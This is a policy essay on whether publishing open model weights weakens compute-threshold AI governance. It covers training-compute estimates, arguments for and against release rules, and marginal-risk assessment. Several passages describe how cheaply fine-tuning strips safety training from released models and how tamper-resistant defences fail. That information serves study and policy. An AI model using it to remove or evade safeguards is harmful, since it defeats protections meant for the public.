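# Does open-weight model release undercut compute-based AI governance?

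## How compute rules work, and the case for applying them before release

Compute governance is the regulation of artificial intelligence (AI) through compute, the chips and data centres that developers need to build and run AI models. Its supporters want governments to act while a model is still in training. Critics reply that such rules become less effective once a developer publishes the finished model for anyone to download.

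A language model is a neural network whose behaviour depends on a very long list of numbers, called weights or parameters. During training, the network reads text in small units called tokens and predicts each next token, and an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly after each batch to improve the predictions. Doing this over trillions of tokens takes an enormous amount of arithmetic, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Training compute is the total for the whole run. Using the finished model, called inference, takes far less arithmetic per answer. Fine-tuning, a short extra round of training that changes how a finished model behaves, also takes far less.

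No single chip can train a large model in a useful time, so developers link thousands of specialised AI chips with fast cables into a cluster, usually inside one data centre. Training produces a set of files containing the model's parameters, or weights. Some developers keep these files on their own servers and sell access, while others put them online. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) calls a model open-weight when anyone can download its parameters and modify them freely. It avoids the term "open source" because many such releases leave out the training data or the full code. An outsider cannot rebuild an open-weight model from scratch but hardly needs to, since the weights already hold the result of the expensive training.

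### Estimating training compute

Regulators who want to single out the largest models need a number, and a short formula gives a good estimate:

C = 6 × N × D

In the formula C ≈ 6ND, C is training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters active for each token, and D is the number of training tokens. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Passing a token forward through the network takes about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, and working backward to find out how each parameter should change takes about four more operations. In mixture-of-experts models, each token passes through only part of the network, so N counts only the parameters in that part. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, uses this convention in its table of open models.

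The training compute of Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released with open weights in July 2024, is easy to estimate because all of the model's parameters are active for every token. Meta trained its 405 billion parameters on 15.6 trillion tokens, so C = 6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12), or about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Meta, 2024) gives the same figure. This is above the EU AI Act's threshold of 10^25 and below the 10^26 threshold in a 2023 US executive order that President Trump later rescinded. A single Nvidia H100 data-centre chip would need about 1,200 years at its full rated speed to do the same work.

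Under this formula, models of similar total size can also differ widely in compute. Trinity Large, another open model, has 400 billion parameters, nearly as many as Llama, but only 13 billion are active for each token. With 17 trillion training tokens, its compute comes to about 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP, less than 1/28 of Llama's. People who draft thresholds disagree about what to include in C. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, reports that some count only the initial training, while others would add later training and even inference.

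### Why begin at training

The fullest case for acting early is *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024). Its nineteen authors came from OpenAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI, a research institute), several universities and other bodies. Some readers will suspect a paper with OpenAI co-authors of favouring AI developers. Heim, Anderljung and colleagues call that suspicion healthy in their summary of the paper, *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*.

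The compute used to train notable models had doubled about every six months since 2010, and basic measures of performance improved smoothly as compute grew. The argument is that a regulator who watches the largest training runs will therefore see most frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models of their time) before the public can use them.

Sastry and colleagues then argue that a government could control compute more easily than data, algorithms or skilled people, because of four properties. Compute is detectable: a cluster of 20,000 H100s that Amazon's cloud business had recently announced would draw more than 25 megawatts before cooling, and a data centre on that scale needs permits and a large power connection. It is excludable, because whoever holds a chip can cut a user off, and two users can't use the same capacity at once. It is quantifiable, since inspectors can count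 chips and look up their speed. Finally, its supply chain is concentrated. TSMC of Taiwan makes the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, and it depends on lithography machines that only ASML of the Netherlands builds. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, add that only three firms make the high-bandwidth memory these chips use.

The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but identified the facilities for only 15%, according to counts cited by Koopmanschap and Barten. Epoch used public sources and looked only for large sites, so a government with inspectors and intelligence agencies should do better. Satellite surveillance may fail below about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s. At 40% of their rated speed, that many chips would need nearly four months for a training run the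 size of Llama's. Chips are therefore detectable in large clusters but less so in small ones.

Finished models are much harder to govern than chips. Sastry and colleagues rate a trained model low on detectability and quantifiability and medium on excludability. They rate it high on concentration, presumably because few organisations can make a frontier model. But the excludability and concentration ratings hold only while the developer guards the weights. Once the weights are published, anyone can easily copy them, and deleting the original does not remove the copies. Sastry and colleagues cite the US government's failed attempt in the 1970s to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm as an example of how hard it is to control information.

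Sastry and colleagues argue that rules on deployment, meaning the use of finished models, are too weak on their own. Most product regulation applies at that stage, through sales standards and liability, but an AI regulator would first have to find the copies. Running one copy takes perhaps a few dozen chips, compared with thousands for training, and copies can spread through theft as well as release. Monitoring only large or sensitive deployments would not be enough, because a single small deployment might suffice to design a pathogen or computer virus that spreads by itself. Fines and lawsuits come too late when the harm is too large for anyone to pay for afterwards. Governments already control the inputs to chemical and nuclear weapons for similar reasons. Sastry and colleagues conclude that oversight of frontier AI must also cover development, and that compute is the most practical place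 to apply it.

In practice, governments would enforce the rules through whoever holds the chips. Most developers rent theirs, so a government could require cloud companies to verify the identity of large customers, as banks do, and to report any customer whose use passes a threshold. The companies could do this without reading customers' data. Heim, Anderljung and Belfield (2024) point out in *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* that a cluster serving users has constant internet traffic, while one training a model typically draws on data stored on site, so traffic patterns can help tell the two apart. A registry could also record the owner of every advanced chip. Sastry and colleagues also sketch more drastic ideas, which they present as speculative: chips that cannot link up in groups above a set size, or chips that start a large job only after several parties have signed it cryptographically.

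### What the supporters concede

Sastry and colleagues grant much of the critics' point. In a footnote, they write that compute governance works less well on small deployments, "especially when model weights are readily available". One person can do a lot of inference with far less compute than training required. Engineers can also compress a large model to run on lesser hardware, and cheap fine-tuning can make a released model less safe. Regulators would still have some ability to see who runs models on the largest scale.

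Some dangerous models may use far less training compute than a threshold specifies. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took fewer than 10^23 operations to train. A threshold low enough to cover a harmful model trained with that much compute would also cover many harmless ones.

The paper's larger concession comes in its conclusion, which advises governments to leave consumer hardware alone, mostly to protect privacy and civil liberties. The paper accepts that, as chips and algorithms improve, risky capabilities will come within reach of what it calls "ungovernable" compute. It recommends that society use the big clusters, which regulators can see, to build defences before the same capabilities become available everywhere else.

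That remedy needs an interval between a capability's first appearance and its general availability, and the release decision partly determines how long that interval lasts. When a developer publishes frontier weights, the interval is at most the time between the end of training and publication, so publishing on the day training ends leaves none. The concession about open weights therefore matters more than its place in a footnote suggests.

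Under a reporting rule, officials learn who is training a large model and when, but the rule does not determine whether the developer may publish the weights. Had such a rule covered Llama 3.1 405B, officials could have known about the training run months before release, and Meta could still have published the weights on the day it chose. To act usefully before release, a government also needs a rule about release itself, and people who favour early oversight disagree widely about such a rule.

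### What to do about release

In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, a 2023 report from GovAI and partner institutions, Seger, Dreksler and colleagues propose deciding model by model whether to open-source. They expect that some highly capable models will be too risky to open, "at least initially", but do not claim that any model of 2023 had reached that point. Their main reason for caution is that a release cannot be reversed. They recommend that developers first assess the risks, including what outsiders could make of the model by fine-tuning it, and give testers fine-tuning access so that they can find out. Built-in filters offer little protection in an open model. Users could easily disable the safety filter in the first version of the image generator Stable Diffusion, and its maker, Stability AI, later removed inappropriate images from the training data instead.

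When an assessment finds serious risks, Seger and colleagues suggest a staged release, in which the developer gradually gives access through channels it controls, observes how people misuse the model, and can still change course. They admit that this gives up some benefits of openness, such as outside scrutiny and a wider spread of influence over AI, but think other arrangements can recover part of them. They also doubt that openness spreads influence as widely as its advocates hope, since only a few organisations have the compute to build the next frontier model.

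The scheme's weakness is that it depends on every developer taking part. Özcan and colleagues, who propose a similar ladder of access based on demonstrated safety, observe that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to open. Seger and colleagues anticipated this problem and wanted governments to impose liability, licensing or fines where the stakes are high enough. Governments could then use a compute threshold for the modest but useful purpose of identifying which developers owe them an assessment of what their models can do.

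In July 2026, after reports that US officials were considering a ban on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models, Anthropic, which sells access to closed models, published a statement by its head, Dario Amodei. He wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open weights, and he called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He wants mandatory safety tests before release for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, with weaker models exempt. He would also keep advanced chips out of China and act against large-scale distillation, the practice of training a model on a stronger model's outputs. The chip controls are meant mainly to stop authoritarian states from building the strongest models, whether or not they publish them. The tests are meant to address misuse, and he says they would have to be global, including China, to be effective.

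Amodei argues that open models may carry more risk because outsiders' use is hard to monitor and nobody can withdraw the weights, and he gives this as a reason to test before release. He does not say what should happen when an open model fails. If the developer may not publish it, mandatory testing amounts to a ban on open release for dangerous models. A closed model with the same raw abilities might still be sold with filters and monitoring. Equal tests could therefore have quite unequal effects, which would favour companies like Anthropic. This is why supporters of open weights find the offer less neutral than it sounds, though it is not an argument against testing.

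Others would prevent dangerous models from being built, so there would be none to release. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted a treaty for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that regards AI far beyond human ability as a threat to human survival. The draft bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP and requires approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Any group of chips with more capacity than 16 H100s must be kept in a declared, monitored facility. It would take 16 H100s about two years to reach 10^24 FLOP.

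This cap is far stricter than any reporting threshold. Llama 3.1 405B used about 38 times as much training compute as the cap allows. Two later open-weight models that Scher and colleagues cite, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, also exceed it, by smaller margins. The article that sets the cap restricts training but not publication.

The draft does not try to control the use of models already in circulation. By mid-2025 there were between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10^24 FLOP, many of them with public weights, and Scher and colleagues say it is not feasible to stop people from running them. They try instead to prevent large modifications by banning further training of old models above 10^23 FLOP. However, runs below 10^22 FLOP need no permission, and removing a model's safeguards takes far less compute than that. Scher and colleagues conclude that a halt has to come before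 anyone trains a system that could do catastrophic harm when run. After that point, governments would have to police inference as well, which they expect to be more invasive.

Anthony Aguirre's example cap in *Keep the Future Human* (2023) is a thousand times higher. He would have the US government halt training runs above 10^27 FLOP and register those above 10^25. Under his counting rule, a fine-tuned model inherits the compute of the model it came from, and a distilled model inherits that of its teacher, so a small team's variant of the open-weight Llama 3.1 405B starts at 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. This closes a loophole on paper but doesn't help a regulator detect the handful of chips the team used. Koopmanschap and Barten find caps from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP among the proposed agreements. Scher and colleagues say such a spread exists because nobody knows how much training produces a dangerous model.

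Explicit opposition to open weights is rarer than these proposals might suggest. Scott Alexander, a blogger who counts himself among AI safety advocates, looked for opponents in August 2026, just after more than a hundred companies, including Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and Meta, had signed a letter supporting open weights. In *Open Questions On Open Weights*, published on Astral Codex Ten, he reported that most AI safety organisations had stayed quietly neutral and that he knew of none that made the issue central to its campaigning. A few backed policies that would end open-weight AI, but they treated this as collateral damage.

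Alexander is also neutral, and his reasons amount to a case against acting early on misuse. He puts the best open model about six months behind the closed frontier. He expects the first AI-assisted attacks to be limited and governments to crack down quickly once they happen. He thinks campaigning for a ban before then would use up political goodwill and fail. He favors acting early on the risk of AI systems seizing power, because a capable system would give no warning. If governments wait for an attack, a ban can prevent the next release but cannot recall weights that attackers already have. Alexander concedes that his position sounds callous and that AI might make bioterrorism vastly more effective before anyone attempts a smaller attack.

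## The case that published weights escape compute rules

Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher who co-founded the teaching and research group fast.ai, made the fullest early case against rules on training in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023). He was responding to *Frontier AI Regulation*, a white paper that proposed safety standards for the strongest models and possibly licences to develop them. Many of its authors had ties to OpenAI or Google. Howard thinks such rules would fail to contain dangerous AI and would give a few companies enormous power.

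### Howard's argument

Howard starts from the premise that a model is a list of numbers, which people can copy for free and pass to their friends. He expects weights to leak through theft, bribery or blackmail even when a company guards them. Organisations that want to obey the law can train their own models. Howard put the cost of GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, at around $100 million, which any of the world's 2,000 largest companies could afford.

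He then argues that nobody can make a general-purpose model safe, just as no manufacturer can make a computer or a pen that can't be used for blackmail. A developer can only restrict people to a narrow, supervised service such as ChatGPT, without access to the model itself. An open model can't be made safe this way, even if it was trained exactly like an approved closed model, because its users can retrain it. A law that requires developers to guarantee safety therefore rules out open frontier models, whether or not its drafters intended that.

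Howard argues that limits on training compute don't help, because people could pool their computers over the internet. The graphics chips in gaming machines can also train models, and he believed in 2023 that the world had more computing capacity in gaming machines than in AI. To stop volunteers from pooling it, governments would have to put surveillance into every manufacturer's chips and watch what people do at home. Howard quotes Yo Shavit, who had designed a monitoring scheme for AI chips and thought that policing personal computers "would be highly unacceptable on ethical grounds". Sastry and colleagues would also exempt home computers, so they and Howard disagree mainly about how much anyone could do with them.

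Howard would regulate uses instead. He argues that a model does nothing until someone connects it to something, so developing one cannot be a harmful act. He favours rules for high-risk applications such as medicine, liability for people who do harm, and compulsory disclosure when someone connects AI to sensitive infrastructure. If a benchtop DNA printer could produce a dangerous pathogen, securing every such printer would be a big job, but smaller and less invasive than restricting all the world's computers.

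Howard's last premise is that licensing would concentrate power. Employees of a few companies would have the full model, while everyone else would have only the supervised service. The insiders could use their model to build better ones, so their lead would grow. The board that granted the licences might become the most powerful body in the world. Howard expects imbalances on that scale to end in violence. He limits this argument to a future in which AI becomes extremely powerful. If progress stalls, he thinks licensing would be wasteful but tolerable.

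The first and last premises seem to conflict, since a few companies can't monopolise something that always leaks. Howard answers that criminals, governments and rich firms would get the full model through leaks, while the law-abiding public would not. This is coherent, but it works best against a regime that closes off all strong models. A rule that held back only the few models that failed a safety test would leave the public with open models that are nearly as capable.

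Regulating use is also difficult because liability deters only people whom a court can find and who have something to lose. Securing laboratories avoids this problem for pathogens, but a software attack may not require any equipment like a DNA printer that could be secured. For software attacks, Howard relies on defenders having models as good as the attackers'. His comparison with pens also doesn't fully support his argument, because a safeguard can prevent a good deal of harm without guaranteeing anything, provided that removing it is expensive.

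### The campaign for open weights

Civil society groups took up the argument about power more readily than the one about enforcement. Mozilla's 2023 *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness* grants that people can abuse open models, but says the same is true of proprietary technology. It calls the idea that only tight proprietary control can protect society "naive at best, dangerous at worst". Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, signed it. In a statement on US Senator Chuck Schumer's website, Mozilla's Mark Surman warned that restrictive licensing would make a few dominant companies "AI's gatekeepers", though he wanted regulation that opened up markets.

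Meta was for some years the largest American company to publish strong models. In *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward* (2024), published alongside new Llama releases, Zuckerberg argued that open models would keep power out of the hands of a few companies and spread the technology "more evenly and safely across society". In *Personal Superintelligence* (2025), however, he wrote that AI beyond human ability would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". Nolan (2025), in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be 'careful about what we choose to open-source'*, took this as a sign that Meta might scale back its open releases.

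Meta nevertheless signed the July industry letter, NVIDIA's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which does not commit its signatories to publishing anything. The signatories argue that open weights let organisations build on advanced models without training their own and avoid dependence on one supplier, and that they give defenders tools to match those of attackers. Some signatories have an obvious commercial interest, since NVIDIA sells chips and Dell sells servers that customers use to run open models.

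The signatories also concede that a developer cannot control weights after releasing them, and that modified versions are "difficult to trace or reverse". They conclude that governments should avoid premature restrictions and tie protections to "real and demonstrated harms". Waiting for harm is hard to reconcile with that concession, and Amodei proposes tests before release to avoid the wait.

### What it costs to alter a released model

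The formula C = 6ND also gives the compute needed for fine-tuning. Training a 70-billion-parameter model on another 10 million tokens takes 6 × (70 × 10^9) × 10^7, or about 4 × 10^18 FLOP, which one H100 running at 40% of its rated speed can do in about three hours. 10^26 FLOP is some 24 million times as much, and the smallest run that MIRI's draft treaty would regulate is around 2,400 times as large.

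*What policy makers need to know about AI* (Howard, 2024) describes a real case involving Qwen 2 72B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Its answers about Taiwan and Xinjiang gave the Chinese government's positions and dismissed reports of detention camps as a lie. After other developers fine-tuned it for about 0.03% of its original training time, it described Taiwan as a sovereign state whose status is in dispute and gave an account of the camps. Western readers will probably call this an improvement and Chinese officials would call it the removal of a safeguard, but the technique takes equally little compute in either case.

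Once a model's weights are published, removing even the safeguards that nearly everyone wants to keep is cheap. In 2023 Simon Lermen, Charlie Rogers-Smith and Jeffrey Ladish removed the safety training from the 70-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2 with one GPU and less than $200.

Researchers have since tried to build safeguards that survive fine-tuning. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reviews the results, which are mostly poor. When other researchers attack these kinds of defence, the best last several hundred steps of fine-tuning and many fail within dozens, although developers often report that their models withstand thousands of hostile training examples. Defences that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency. Users have already published thousands of text models that they fine-tuned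 specifically to disable safeguards.

Developers have done better by keeping dangerous material out of the training data. Models trained on filtered data have resisted thousands of steps of fine-tuning, and in one experiment the filtering took less than 1% of the compute used for training, although it also removed many harmless documents. But filtering seems to work better on a whole field of science than on toxic text, and one attempt on OpenAI's gpt-oss was ineffective. A model that has learned nothing about biological threats can still answer questions about them when a user supplies a textbook or a scientific paper.

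Casper and colleagues, some of whom developed the filtering, write that thousands of steps of fine-tuning may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. The strongest known defences therefore haven't pushed the price beyond what an individual can pay. Finding suitable training data might be a bigger obstacle, but they consider that unclear.

The evidence largely supports Howard on alteration, because altering a published model uses too little compute to cross any threshold and no safeguard yet prevents it. But the most durable protection found so far is filtering the training data, which developers do on their own machines before release. Officials who knew about a large training run in advance could ask what the developer had left out of the data, which counts against Howard's view that governments should regulate only use.

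The largest models are somewhat harder to alter. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) expect misuse of the biggest open models to come mostly from well-resourced groups, because serving and fine-tuning them takes substantial compute and expertise. They write for Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes open-weight models.

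The obstacle to fine-tuning a very large model is memory more than arithmetic. Kimi K3, whose weights the Chinese company Moonshot AI published in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, of which 104 billion are active for each token, according to the company's *Kimi K3* model card. Fine-tuning it on 10 million tokens would take about 6 × 10^18 FLOP, only about 50% more than for the 70-billion-parameter model, but the hardware has to hold all 2.8 trillion parameters. Only one capable group needs to manage this, however. Tse and colleagues point out that a professional team can strip a model's safeguards and publish the result, which people without those skills can then download.

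### What it takes to run one

The machine a user needs to run a model depends mostly on the model's size. At four bits per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters takes up about 4 gigabytes, which fits in the memory of an ordinary laptop. Kimi K3's developers also stored most of its weights at four bits, but the full set came to 1,561 gigabytes when the cloud company Hyperstack downloaded it.

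Moonshot AI's launch post, *Kimi K3* (2026), recommends running the model on 64 or more linked accelerators, or AI chips, for efficiency, but the minimum is much lower. *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), from the developers of vLLM, a popular open-source program for running models, puts the minimum at eight AMD MI355X chips or eight Nvidia B300s, though the model barely fits on the B300s. With the slightly older B200, a user needs 16. A configuration in Nvidia's *Kimi-K3* deployment guide uses 32 H200s, which are older still, to run one copy. Hyperstack ran the model on rented chips for $64 an hour, or about $1,500 a day.

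Few people have such a server at home, but a criminal group could easily rent one. Oversight of cloud companies therefore still gives governments some control over the use of the largest open models. How much control depends on the cut-off they set. Checks on customers who rent thousands of chips for training would miss someone who rents eight. MIRI's draft treaty would probably cover that server, since eight B300s do roughly the work of 18 H100s, just over the treaty's limit of 16. An ordinary cloud regulation would have to cover quite small customers to do the same.

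*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) examines twenty ways to monitor, verify or restrict the running of models, with the major commercial providers in mind. Fifteen rely on technology that a provider already has in production. But they work only when the company running the model cooperates and the user is not very capable, and none is adequate against a state that runs models itself. Fine-tuning removes the controls inside a model but can leave those on the provider's platform in place.

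Inference is also hard to supervise. Training involves a few customers placing large, long orders, whereas inference involves many small requests, often from other programs, and inspecting those intrudes much more on privacy. Someone who rents bare chips and loads a private copy of an open model need not send the cloud company any requests. The company would know who pays for the chips and how heavily they are used, but little about what they are used for.

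Cloud oversight can therefore help against an operation that needs many copies, such as a business selling access to a model without safeguards. It does little against one customer running one copy, and nothing against someone running a small model on a laptop. Sastry and colleagues conceded most of these points.

Tse and colleagues see the websites that distribute models, such as Hugging Face, as another place to put checks on users. These checks also have limits, since restrictions on an original model often disappear when someone uploads an altered version. A developer has far more control before it publishes the weights. In August 2026, Z.AI cited possible misuse as its reason for releasing GLM-5.3 in stages. It first let vetted security partners test the model, then offered wider access through its own servers, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations.

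### How much risk a release adds

Defenders of open weights also argue that most releases add little danger. The standard version of this argument comes from *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), by Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues. Its central concept is marginal risk, which *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) describes as how much a model increases risks beyond what is already within reach. If a library book explains how to do something dangerous, a model that gives the same explanation adds almost no risk.

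Kapoor and colleagues set out six steps for assessing the marginal risk of open models. An analyst names a specific threat, then describes the risk that would exist without open models and the defences already in place. The analyst then presents evidence of what open models add, judges how easily society could defend against the added risk, and states the uncertainties and assumptions. When Kapoor and colleagues applied these steps to published research on dangers such as cyberattacks and bioweapons, they found the research insufficient to establish the marginal risk.

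The argument reached Washington almost at once. In March 2024, while the US Commerce Department was collecting comments on open models, Mozilla and the Center for Democracy and Technology organised a joint letter that urged "great caution" about regulating the models' publication and asked policymakers to consider marginal risks (Mozilla, 2024). That July, the department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) advised the government to monitor open models for risks but not to restrict the ones then available. It found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out for later models.

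A lack of evidence is a fair reason not to ban something, but it doesn't show that the risk is small. The NTIA's advice also needs a rule for what officials should do when monitoring finds something bad. Zhang observes that government bodies consider restricting the release of frontier weights one of the strongest safeguards, yet have no clear mechanism for deciding when to use it.

Marginal risk is hard to measure because it depends on the choice of baseline. In August 2025, before releasing gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI tested it on practical knowledge and troubleshooting relevant to biological weapons. Zhang reports that it scored just 1.2 percentage points below the company's best closed model. Other open models of the time, including DeepSeek's R1-0528 and Moonshot's Kimi K2, performed comparably, so gpt-oss added little to what was already openly available. The same score looks much more serious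 if the baseline is a world where such ability existed only behind a monitored service. OpenAI's researchers concluded that the release could add new biological capabilities.

Each release also becomes part of the baseline for the next. Tse and colleagues warn that small increases in risk can compound into a large one even when every release looks acceptable. If ten successive models each raised some risk by 5%, the total would rise by 63%. A marginal-risk test therefore needs to compare each release with a fixed baseline as well as the moving one.

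Marginal risk may also grow with capability. A weak model repeats what a search engine would find, while a strong one can help its user with problems that written instructions don't cover. Tse and colleagues cite evidence that removing safeguards increases dangerous abilities more in larger models. They therefore want developers to judge an open model by the most that a well-resourced group could get it to do, and to treat it as dangerous at a lower level of capability than a closed one. They limit this advice to misuse and accidents because they found no substantial evidence that open release increases the risk of losing control of AI.

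Defenders' access to the same models might offset some of this, as the July letter's signatories argue. Zhang is doubtful, because a defender has to cover every weakness while an attacker needs only one success. Zhang also cites an early poll in which experts leaned towards attackers having the advantage, at least in the short term.

Tse and colleagues turn the marginal-risk argument into a sliding scale. They propose light evaluation for an open model well behind the closed frontier, standardised tests for one level with it, and outside audits and the most intensive testing before release for one ahead of it. Moonshot reported that Kimi K3 trailed only two closed models at launch, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. That places it close to the middle category, for which the NTIA's 2024 advice, which concerned much weaker models, offers little guidance.

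## Whether frontier training still needs large, visible clusters

Supporters of compute governance can accept that published weights are beyond control and still defend rules on training. That defence works only if new capabilities keep appearing first in training runs that are too large to hide. Open models that come close to the frontier despite being trained with far less compute cast doubt on that premise.

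### How far open models trail closed ones

In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models trailed the best models overall by three months on average. It measures the lag with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that combines many benchmarks. For the first five months of 2026, it put the lag at four months, or 8 ECI points, which is about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

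The lag in hacking skills seems to be longer. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of findings, puts it at six to seven months as of October 2026 and lists Z.AI's GLM-5.3 as the best open model. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the older GLM-5.2 matched closed models from four months earlier on 70 short tasks. On a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, it got as far as a model almost seven months older. The simulated networks had no active defenders, and AISI warned that open models might not repeat the large jump that closed models made in April 2026. Epoch and AISI use different tests, so the October figure doesn't prove that the gap has widened.

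A lag is the time between two releases, and developers can close it with more chips, better methods or help from someone else's model. It may also understate the gap in capabilities because leading American companies keep some of their best capabilities private, as Heim and Huang pointed out in a January 2025 essay. Epoch's estimates of training compute are more direct evidence on whether frontier training still needs large, visible clusters.

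| Model | Released | Weights | Training compute (FLOP) | ECI score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | Closed | 5.0 × 10^26 | 147 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Closed | 6.6 × 10^25 | 150 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | Open | 4.2 × 10^24 | 146 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | Open | 5.8 × 10^24 | 148 |

Kimi K2.5 scored within two points of GPT-5 with about one-eleventh of the compute, and slightly above Grok 4 with about 1/86 of the compute. Epoch calls its compute figures for the two closed models speculative, and the margins of error on all four scores overlap. Even so, both open models were trained with far less compute than the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, which is a problem for anyone who expects a threshold to cover near-frontier models.

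### Why a fixed capability gets cheaper

Part of the explanation is algorithmic efficiency, the performance a developer gets from a given amount of compute. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) combines this with the falling price of hardware. Over time, better chips provide more operations per dollar, and better algorithms get more performance from those operations. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

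Pilz and colleagues distinguish two effects of rising compute efficiency. The access effect is that more developers can reach a given level of performance, because the investment it requires falls over time. The performance effect is that the same investment buys better performance over time. The largest spenders benefit from the performance effect as much as anyone, so they should keep discovering new capabilities first, including dangerous ones, while older capabilities spread to other developers.

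If the compute needed for some capability falls by a factor of r each year, the time it takes to fall from C₀ to C₁ is

t = log(C₀/C₁) / log(r)

Suppose that r is 3 and that a capability first appears in a model trained with 10^26 FLOP. Reaching that capability will take 10^25 FLOP after log(10)/log(3), or about 2.1, years. If the largest runs kept to their long-term trend of quadrupling every year, they would grow about 18-fold over the same period, to nearly 2 × 10^27 FLOP. Those runs would stay visible, but a regulator who wanted to keep track of the original capability would have to lower the threshold tenfold. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives a median forecast of 165 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, so regulators could have many models to track even without lowering the threshold.

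This trend explains only part of the compute gap in the table. Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5, and a threefold yearly improvement would cut the compute needed by a factor of about 1.7 in that time, but the estimated gap is a factor of 11. Moonshot may have been unusually efficient, learned from stronger models or tuned its model to the kinds of tasks in the index, or Epoch's estimate for GPT-5 may be too high.

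Pilz and colleagues also describe an exception to their model. If a leader publishes its weights, everyone else can skip the investment, and the access effect takes a day instead of years.

### Compute as a measure of risk

Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, argues that training compute is the wrong thing for regulators to measure. Cleaner data, better training methods and extra computation at the time of use all improve a model without adding much to its training compute. One of Hooker's examples is Llama 3 8B, which easily outperformed the far larger Falcon 180B. Hooker finds no justification in any of the policies for setting the threshold at 10^25 or 10^26 operations, and doubts that anyone can predict which abilities will emerge at which scale.

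The examples are weaker than they look because they compare numbers of parameters, and a small model can use a lot of compute if it trains on enough text. In Epoch's estimates, Llama 3.1 8B took 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP, almost as much as Alibaba's Qwen1.5-72B, which has nine times as many parameters. Hooker's wider point about instability is stronger, and the table above supports it. Hooker suggests replacing the fixed number with a threshold that moves with each year's models, together with an index of several measures of risk.

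Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, respond to Hooker by name. They agree that compute is a crude proxy for risk, but they propose using it only as a first filter. Under their proposal, a developer whose model exceeds the compute threshold would have to notify the government and evaluate the model, and the results would determine what safeguards it needs. For that purpose, compute has advantages that better measures of risk lack. A developer can estimate it before training starts, a cloud company can check it, and a developer who uses less compute to stay under the threshold will generally end up with a weaker model.

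False alarms are tolerable in a first filter because they lead only to some paperwork and testing. Misses are more serious, especially with open weights, which can't be withdrawn after release the way a closed model can. A 10^25 filter would not have caught either of the open models in the table.

Heim and Koessler also recommended counting only the initial training, partly because later training usually added about 1% to the total. That advice is now dated, since *Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026) describes training after the initial run as increasingly resource-intensive since late 2024. The paper is mainly about improvements made after all training has ended. Users can let a model compute for longer on each problem, build software around it that gives it tools and coordinates several copies, or combine it with assets such as classified data. One technique for using extra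 computation let a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model perform on a par with OpenAI's much larger o3-mini. DeepSeek-V3.2 beat the generally stronger Gemini 3 on several benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens.

Goemans and colleagues at Google DeepMind and GovAI conclude that governments should regulate systems, companies and cloud services as well as models. They acknowledge that model-level rules depend largely on closed models keeping a lead, and cheap inference can shrink that lead. At list prices, AISI paid about $85 for each long hacking run with Anthropic's Opus models and estimated that a run with DeepSeek V4-Pro would cost $1.19. An attacker could therefore try the weaker DeepSeek model about 70 times for the price of one Opus run.

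In the ChinaTalk interview *AI Geopolitics in the Age of Test-Time Compute*, Heim explains that a model that spends ten seconds on an answer instead of one ties up hardware that other users need. Compute therefore still limits how many people can use a strong model at once, but it hardly limits one determined user with a rented server.

### DeepSeek-V3 and the $5.6 million run

The Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024 and reported a training cost of $5.576 million. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), this is the cost of 2.788 million hours on Nvidia H800 chips at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. The figure covers the final training run but not earlier research and experiments. Heim and Huang add that it excludes staff, data and infrastructure.

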